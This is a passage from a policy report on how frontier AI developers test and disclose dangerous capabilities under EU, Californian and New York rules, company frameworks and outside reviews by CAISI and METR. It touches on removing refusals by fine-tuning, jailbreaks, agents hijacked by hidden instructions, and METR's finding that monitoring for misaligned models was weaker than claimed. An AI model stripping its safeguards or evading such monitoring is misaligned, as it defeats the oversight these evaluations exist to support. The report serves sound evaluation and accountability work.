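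The Code also gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate testing period for most risks and methods. SecureBio had less time than that to test GPT-6.2 Astra.

Signatories must also have independent outsiders test the model before release, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or the developer has searched early and found nobody qualified. An evaluator does not count as independent if it depends on the developer financially. An evaluator that is paid a fee for one assessment may still count as independent, but one that gets most of its income from a single developer probably would not.

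After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when publishing a finding would itself increase the risk. METR had no such protection when it reviewed gpt-oss.

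### What the AI Office sees and what the public sees

Signatories send the AI Office a report that includes:

- all results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks, with an explanation of how the testers elicited and scored them
- a comparison of scores across model versions and test settings
- a comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and with the model fully elicited
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
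- the access and resources that internal and outside evaluators had

This is close to what Bowen and colleagues proposed, except that the information goes to a regulator instead of the public. The AI Office would see the results for all three configurations of Heron 2, the fictional model that reached its hacking threshold only in its helpful-only form. The developer would also have to explain why no outsider had tested the model.

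The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. A developer that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can submit the full report up to 15 business days late if it promptly sends an interim version with its reasons for releasing the model. The AI Office may therefore see the detailed test results only after release, which is too late for an open-weight model.

The public gets much less information. Signatories must publish a summary of the report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The summary must include high-level descriptions of the results and protections. It might only need to say that Heron 2 reached its hacking threshold and has classifiers to block misuse, without giving any scores or configurations.

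The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for new models since August 2, 2026. It can request information, demand access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Next Web reported in August 2026 that fines can reach 3% of a company's global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Hill's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains that enforcement starts in August 2027 for models that were already on the market when the duties began in August 2025.

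### Open weights under the EU rules

The AI Act exempts some open-source models from its transparency duties, but Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes that this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Developers of open-source models with systemic risk must run the same tests and submit the same reports as developers of closed models.

In practice, the tests should be harder for open-weight models. The Code requires safeguards to be robust enough against fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaks, given how the developer plans to release the model. A developer that publishes weights can hardly rely on refusal training, so it has to show that the risk is acceptable even after someone removes the refusals. Its tests must also match the abilities of likely attackers, who can fine-tune the weights, so the Code seems to require something like OpenAI's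 malicious fine-tuning, although it never uses the term.

The Code doesn't require a developer to protect a model's weights from theft once it has published them, or if the model is closed but less capable than some open-weight model. The second exemption is sensible because a thief could download the better model instead, but a closed model can be weaker overall and still be stronger in biology. The Code doesn't specify how to compare two such models.

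The Code's exception for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an acceptable reference model could allow risk to build up gradually. These models need neither outside evaluation nor a public summary. They must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, but the developer can disregard minor increases in ability that don't materially increase the risk. If each new model became the reference for the next, these small increases could add up to a large one. The Code limits this danger by requiring a safety margin in the comparison and a reference model that either went through a full assessment itself or predates the Code.

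### California and New York

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. Its main duties apply to developers that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

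These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, a policy on how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They can do this in a system card. The text of the law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), does not require developers to test without safeguards or to specify which version produced a result.

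If Heron 2's developer had tested only the public product, it could probably have met the disclosure duty by reporting that the model solved 18 of 120 tasks, below the threshold of 60. But SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that knew the helpful-only variant had solved 72 tasks would take a legal risk by publishing only the public product's score as evidence of safety.

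A developer that never tested a helpful-only variant would be in a better position, because the prohibition exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. This gives developers a reason to avoid the more informative test. That incentive should weaken as testing without safeguards becomes normal, because a developer that skips it will find it harder to argue that its statement was reasonable.

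Developers can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Large developers also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally. These summaries are exempt from public records requests.

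SB 53 treats publishing weights as one way to deploy a model, so a developer that does this must make the same disclosures as one that offers the model through an API. The developer does not have to test modified versions. Someone who downloads a frontier model, removes its refusals and publishes the result seems to have no obligations under the law, because it applies only to those who used, or intend to use, the required computing power themselves.

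SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risk from information that is already public in a similar form, but only if the information is available from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore can't claim this exclusion by making the marginal-risk argument that a rival's open-weight model already provides the same dangerous information.

The computing thresholds are probably a bigger gap. OpenAI used 2.1 million H100 hours to train gpt-oss-120b. At the chip's peak of about 10¹⁵ operations a second for ordinary 16-bit training, that comes to at most 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the EU's threshold and less than a tenth of California's. OpenAI's tests of the model were more thorough than most, but neither threshold would have required them. The revenue threshold also fits open-weight developers poorly, since a model that is free to download can spread widely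 and earn its developer very little.

New York's RAISE Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) lists almost the same disclosures as SB 53, though developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject in their frameworks. As in California, the list neither requires tests without safeguards nor sets a separate duty for open weights.

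| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Registration with the state | No | Yes |

New York originally planned penalties ten times as high (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). The state opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). A week later, the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

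The most useful difference may be that New York's new AI office can consider additional reporting or publication requirements under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (Public.Law, 2026). The office could probably use this power, without a new law, to make developers disclose how safeguards were configured for each result.

Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, which applies from 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as focusing on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

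### Federal bills

In early December 2026, Congress was considering three major proposals, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, which was still a discussion draft. All three would set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before the release of an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

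Approval before release would matter most for open-weight models. Current state laws allow a developer to publish its risk summary and its weights at the same time.

### China

China's main rules on generative AI services date from 2023 and apply to both open and closed models. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found that the rules focus on content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and put less emphasis on testing advanced models for unexpected abilities. The paper is from July 2025, a year before GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, so it is weak evidence about what Chinese regulators now expect. It mentions no duty to test modified versions or to disclose safeguard configurations.

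Chinese developers that offer their most advanced models in the EU must comply with the AI Act. The Act would be hard to enforce against an open-weight developer with no European business, since Europeans could keep using copies they had already downloaded.

### What company policies promise

Several companies' policies are more specific about test configurations than the state laws are. The table describes these policies as of December 2025, when METR collected the relevant passages. Companies revise them fairly often.

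| Company | Safeguards during capability tests | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A version with "a negligible rate of safety-based refusals", which may be a separate variant | Fine-tuning "if the weights will be released" |
| Anthropic | Models "without safety mechanisms", with at least basic fine-tuning to reduce refusals | No separate rule in its passage on elicitation, but tests should assume that someone may steal the weights |
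| Google DeepMind | "Appropriate scaffolding and other augmentations", with no mention of refusals | The company may accept the security risk if it judges that the benefits of open release outweigh the risks |
| Meta | A version that allows for the tools and scaffolds an attacker might use, with no mention of refusals | Tests should reflect how the company plans to release the model |

OpenAI's policy has the clearest wording on open weights. It also treats a decision to release weights as a change that can require a new assessment, even if the company has already tested the model as a closed product. Anthropic's policy is just as clear on safeguards, and because it assumes theft of the weights, it leads to much the same tests as a planned release would.

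Meta's wording could justify testing a maliciously fine-tuned version of a model, because anyone who downloads the weights can fine-tune them. But it also lets the company consider an attacker's costs and other practical barriers, so Meta could argue that such fine-tuning is unnecessary. Google DeepMind's wording would allow the company to test only a model that refuses harmful requests, although the company may do more than its policy promises.

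Some other companies are more explicit than Google DeepMind and Meta. Microsoft's policy includes fine-tuning a model to improve the ability under test, and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, promises to overcome the model's refusals. None of the twelve companies with policies on METR's list is Chinese, so the list has no comparable wording from Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot AI.

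These passages concern how to run the tests, and none requires the company to publish which configuration produced each score. Özcan and colleagues observed that Meta's framework contained no commitment to public disclosure. Readers therefore depend mostly on what each company chooses to put in its model reports.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, so their promises about testing also have legal force. If OpenAI tested a frontier model only in a version that often refused, it could face a penalty for breaking its own policy, while a company with a vaguer policy could run the same test without violating anything. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) notes that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation.

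Stelling and colleagues scored twelve company frameworks against 65 criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Most of the frameworks used vague phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. The criteria are demanding for such a young industry, but a framework that combined the best existing commitment on each criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could promise much more by adopting commitments that others have already made.

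SB 53 also lets a large developer change its framework without the state's approval, but if the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer could therefore drop a commitment to test helpful-only variants, as long as it published the revised framework and explained why.

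## Checking a published report and what it withholds

A developer can comply with every applicable law and policy and still publish a score without the details needed to interpret it. Readers have to look for those details, often in an appendix, footnote or chart caption.

### Six things to look for

| Item | What a good report includes | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The ability and threat in question, and the score that would count as dangerous | The score supports no conclusion about risk, since 40% may be alarming on one test and harmless on another |
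| Version tested | The exact checkpoint and how it differs from the released model | The result may describe an earlier, weaker model |
| Safeguard configuration | Which safeguards were on in each test | A low score may be due to the safeguards, so it is poor evidence about stolen or published weights |
| Refusals | How many there were and how the evaluators counted them | The model's ability may be higher than the score by as much as the refusal rate |
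| Effort | Scaffold, token budget, number of attempts, extra training and time spent on jailbreaks | A low score may be far below what the model can do |
| Comparison | Which models or people, and under what conditions | "No more capable than existing models" may reflect a difference in setup |

The claim is the best place to start, because missing details weaken a low score much more than a high one. The token budget hardly matters if a developer reports that its model crossed a threshold and that it has added protections, but the reader needs all six items if the developer reports that the model fell short. When one is missing, the reader can assume the least favourable plausible value and check whether the conclusion still holds.

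A reader can check whether refusals could have kept a model below a threshold by subtracting the model's score from the threshold. Suppose a developer reports that a model solved 35% of hacking tasks, below a threshold of 50%, and doesn't mention refusals. If refusals counted as failures and the model refused less than 15% of the tasks, it would have stayed below the threshold even if it had solved every task it refused. If it refused more, it might have crossed the threshold without refusals. A refusal rate from a similar test in the same report can serve as a rough guide to how often the model refused.

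Comparisons with other models also need checking. McCaslin and colleagues cite cases where companies compared their models with outdated scores from competitors. Those cases concerned general ability, where a company wants its model to look better than its rivals. In a safety report, a developer has the opposite incentive, because it benefits if its model seems no more capable than those already available. Readers should check that the rival models did not have better tools or more training for the test.

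In a long report, searching for "helpful-only", "refus", "checkpoint", "mitigation" and "tokens" turns up most of this information in a few minutes.

### Grading CAISI's GLM-5.2 report

In its report on GLM-5.2, CAISI describes its setup in an appendix of about a page that includes a short note on safeguards. The table grades this information against STREAM's three elicitation criteria. This is only an illustration, because McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM for chemical and biological tests in developers' model reports, while CAISI is a government body and tested mostly other subjects.

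| Criterion | What CAISI disclosed | What is missing | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | It ran a compressed GLM-5.2 and checked it against two published scores. The closed models had their system-level safeguards off | Whether the closed models were otherwise identical to the released ones | 1 for GLM-5.2, 0.5 for the closed models |
| Safeguards | Model-level safeguards were on for every model, and CAISI tested no abliterated versions | Whether testers tried to get around refusals in the capability tests, and how often the models refused | 0.5 |
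| Elicitation | The scaffold, the budgets and the special prompt for mathematics | Reasoning and sampling settings for the closed models, and the exact values for GLM-5.2 | 0.5 |

The tests of GLM-5.2 therefore score 2 points out of 3, and those of the closed models score 1.5. Another grader could easily differ by half a point. McCaslin and colleagues had five people score two model reports with a late draft of STREAM, then clarified some of its wording in response to their feedback.

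CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 gets the full point on model version because it gave evidence that compression had done little harm, and STREAM accepts even a brief verbal estimate of such a difference. On elicitation, CAISI says it used Z.ai's recommended settings but doesn't list the values. A reader could probably find them on Z.ai's page, but STREAM gives no credit for information outside the report. CAISI also says it ran ExploitBench "with AutoNudge on" but doesn't explain what that does.

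The missing details about the closed models don't weaken CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 trailed the best of them, because refusals or a low reasoning setting would only have made their lead look smaller. The size of that lead is less certain, and so is any estimate in months based on it.

CAISI could have earned the full point on safeguards with two more sentences. One would state whether testers tried to bypass refusals in the capability tests and, if not, why not. The other would give the number of refusals for each model and benchmark.

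Two smaller errors show why it is useful to read the whole document. The caption of one chart gives the wrong appendix for the safeguard configuration, so a reader who turned there would find a table of scores and might conclude that CAISI had never described the configuration. The cover is dated July 8, 2026, but the text includes a stock-market value for Z.ai from July 17, so CAISI evidently changed the document after the cover date. This change is harmless, but anyone who cites a figure from an online report should note the day they downloaded it.

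### How developers' reports compare

The Future of Life Institute recorded what eight developers had disclosed about their safety tests as of November 2025. The entries differ greatly between developers, though the institute did not score them. The table summarises the entries and adds a column for how each developer released the model.

| Developer and model | Weights | Biology and chemistry | Hacking | Automating AI research | Scheming and deception |
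|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | Details | Details | Details | Details |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Closed | Details | Details | Details | Details |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | Details | Details | Details | Scope, with methods in a separate paper |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Closed | Details | Details | Nothing | Details |
| Alibaba, Qwen3-Max | Closed | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
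| Meta, Llama 4 | Open | A mention of tests | Some details | Nothing | Nothing |
| DeepSeek, R1 | Open | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Open | Only that it tested the released version | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Developers of closed models disclosed something in 15 of 20 cases, and developers of open-weight models in 3 of 12. The difference by country is larger. The five American companies disclosed something in 17 of 20 cases, and the three Chinese companies in 1 of 12. One of the Chinese models is closed, and Meta is the only American company in the table with an open-weight model, so the table can't show whether the lower disclosure is related to publishing weights or to the developer's country. OpenAI's detailed account of its gpt-oss tests shows that an open-weight release can come with a thorough report.

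In the table, "details" means only that the developer described its tests, which may have been poor, and "nothing" does not prove that a developer ran no tests. The table is also a year old, and reporting can change quickly. CAISI notes that Z.ai published no results on hacking, safeguards or agent security (whether an attacker can hijack the model with instructions hidden in an email or document) for GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. Two months later, Z.ai listed several hacking scores for GLM-5.3.

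Outsiders can partly make up for what an open-weight developer doesn't report by testing the model themselves. CAISI downloaded and tested GLM-5.2, and its report is dated 22 days after the release. Nobody could do the same for a closed model without the developer's help. But the outside tests of GLM-5.2 came after the model was public, too late for a bad result to stop the release.

### Why developers withhold details

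Some details are dangerous to publish. McCaslin and colleagues' examples include instructions for a critical step in making a weapon and little-known facts about a specific pathogen. A description of a successful jailbreak can also help attackers if the jailbreak still works. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds a commercial reason for withholding details: some safety-relevant information, such as how much computing power the company uses and how it trains its models, is valuable to competitors.

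These reasons justify different amounts of secrecy. A developer can black out the pathogen in a sample question and still show how hard the question is. It has much less reason to hide the number of refusals, the token budget or whether the classifiers were on, because these details are of little use to an attacker. CAISI, AISI and SecureBio all publish at least some of them.

STREAM lets a developer leave out sensitive information without losing points if the developer confirms in its report that it gave that specific information to an independent party, such as a government institute, which then provides a statement about it. This attestation is meant to make up for what the report omits. The rule also covers elicitation, where a developer may be unable to show how hard it tried to draw out a model's capabilities without revealing secret methods.

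The word sometimes has a weaker meaning. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a yes-or-no statement by a company to its evaluator. OpenAI once gave METR a statement of this kind, saying that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. This is useful to an evaluator but isn't an independent check, because the company is vouching for itself.

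A useful attestation is specific. The developer of Heron 2, the fictional closed model whose disclosure appeared earlier, withheld its test tasks and a jailbreak and had no outside testing. An institute could fill part of that gap with a statement like this:

> We read 40 of the 120 tasks, chosen at random, and consider 37 of them realistic. We reproduced the jailbreak on the original version and confirmed that it fails on the current one. We did not run the capability tests ourselves. The developer was allowed to remove hazardous details from this statement, but not our findings, and it removed nothing.

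A reader would then know what the institute had checked, what it had taken on trust and whether the developer had edited the result. The reader could not learn any of this from the statement "An independent expert reviewed our evaluations."

Attestation could be especially useful for open-weight models. In the model card for Inkling, Thinking Machines Lab published its conclusion about the modified versions but not their scores, perhaps because a full account would help others repeat the fine-tuning. One of the outside organisations with early access could state how close those scores came to a dangerous level, without describing the training. The statement would be most valuable if made before the release.

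### How much access outside evaluators need

An outsider's statement is only as reliable as their access allows. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access, and in January 2026 Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access to make that term more precise.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries to the model, its earlier checkpoints and helpful-only variants, with its written reasoning visible and classifiers on or off | System prompt, broad topics in the training data, how well the safeguards perform, and the company's assertions about its own tests | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
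| AL2 | AL1, plus fine-tuning on any data, control over sampling, classifier responses and the probability of each output token | AL1, plus the settings used in deployment and detailed descriptions of the company's tests | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in ability |
| AL3 | AL2, plus the model's internal activity, fine-tuning with a custom training objective and full access to the classifiers | AL2, plus a breakdown of the training data, the design of the scaffold, and full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | The largest jumps, or a release that depends on the result |

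Deeper access can make tests more precise and harder to fool. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a multiple-choice question 30% of the time. An evaluator who can only ask it 25 times will get an estimate with a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. One who can see the probability of each answer can read off the 30% directly. Seeing these probabilities helps less with models that reason at length before they answer, because the probabilities depend on the reasoning, which varies from run to run. Fine-tuning is probably the more important addition at AL2, since it can bring out abilities that prompting misses.

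The risks also grow with access. Output probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design. An evaluator's notes on how to bypass a classifier would help an attacker who stole them, and a dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. An evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry one company's methods to another. The developer also has to assign staff to supervise the work, and a long evaluation can delay a release or leave the evaluator with a version that is out of date by launch.

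Charnock and colleagues argue that companies can manage most of this with methods from other industries. A company can give evaluators temporary accounts, log everything they open, and have them work through an interface so that the weights never leave its servers. A single contact person at the company saves time on both sides. The argument is persuasive for AL2, which they consider clearly within reach. AL3 is less certain, because at the time of their paper no outside evaluator had tried that level of access on a closed model.

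Their labels are slightly misleading. They describe AL1 as "minimal information", yet it includes the architecture and measured performance of the safety filters, details they class elsewhere as substantial. AL1 also gives evaluators a helpful-only model and four weeks of access, more than many have had. UK AISI and Apollo Research, a safety lab, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and SecureBio had about three weeks with GPT-6.2 Astra.

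Once an open-weight model is released, anyone with enough hardware gets almost the model access of AL3, including the ability to fine-tune the model and examine its internal activity. But they may get less information than AL1 requires, because the developer doesn't have to reveal anything about the training data or its own tests. Outside evaluators mainly lack time before the release and knowledge of what the developer already found.

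### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes redacted versions of its regular reports on the risks from its models and lets METR read fuller versions. METR's reviews mostly cover AI research and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) rather than biology or hacking, but they are still among the best public examples of what a reviewer can add when the evidence is secret.

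The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), released in August, makes eight numbered claims about misalignment in high-stakes settings. It also includes a review of the risk assessment by Anthropic's own model, Claude, which is no substitute for an outside review. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) followed in October. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm had indeed been low in July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

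After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public report, the reviewers came to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would have been too confident in the monitoring and had no way to discover the mistake. The best argument for attestation is that the review corrected this overconfidence.

But the correction is hard to use because the public can't examine the examples or judge how serious they were. A reader knows to trust the monitoring less, but not how much less. Other experts can't dispute METR's reading of the examples. A company deciding whether to copy Anthropic's monitoring would learn that it has weaknesses, but would need the examples to avoid those weaknesses.

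For METR's review, Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal report and had no wider access to the company's data or systems. If Anthropic's staff had left an incident out of that report, METR would probably not have known. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review. It did neither, and the changes METR made after the company's comments were minor and did not affect the conclusions. Still, a veto can bias which reviews the public sees, because people don't learn about the suppressed ones. A company could remove this doubt by announcing every review before it starts.

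About two weeks later, METR published an assessment, based on much deeper access, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The public and private versions of Anthropic's report differed in emphasis on how much AI had sped up work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its best guess slightly under two and thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

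If the central estimate were 1.97 with a standard error of 0.2 (an invented figure), the chance that the true factor exceeded 2 would be about 44%. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, which would reduce that chance somewhat. But "not yet by a factor of 2" suggests much more certainty than Anthropic had. The public wording matched the central estimate, so a reviewer who was asked only whether it was accurate could have approved it. Reviewers should also say whether the public version would leave readers with the same impression as the private one.

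METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so deeper access did not mean that the public saw more. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could share its main conclusions, disclose that redactions had occurred and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The format is worth copying because it shows readers which conclusions they have to take on trust.

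METR stated that nothing redacted from its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, was important to its conclusions except where the report noted it. A reader who trusts METR can therefore set aside most worries about the redacted text.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with ties that close might have to withdraw from an audit.

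The ties are a good reason for caution, but METR's record suggests that it doesn't simply repeat Anthropic's views. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. The objection about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access in October, but it did so voluntarily and could presumably withdraw that access if it disliked the team's findings, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisors.

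Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that keeping evidence secret would be a problem even with a perfectly independent reviewer. The science of loss-of-control risk is young and has no settled methods for measuring whether a model might undermine human control. An auditor can check a company's accounts against established rules, but a reviewer of a risk report mostly has to use judgment. If the evidence stays secret, other researchers can't test that judgment or develop better rules from it.

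This criticism applies strongly to claims that no single test can confirm, such as Anthropic's claim that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. It applies less to the biology and hacking tests in most model reports, because an outsider can rerun a benchmark and compare scores.

A developer could promise to publish what it redacted for commercial reasons after a year or two. Details about how a company trained its models in July 2026 will probably be worth little to competitors by 2028, and SB 53 already requires large developers to keep the unredacted versions until well after that. Publication would come too late to inform decisions about the model, but it would let outsiders check how good the reviewers' judgment had been. Details about pathogens would have to stay secret for much longer.
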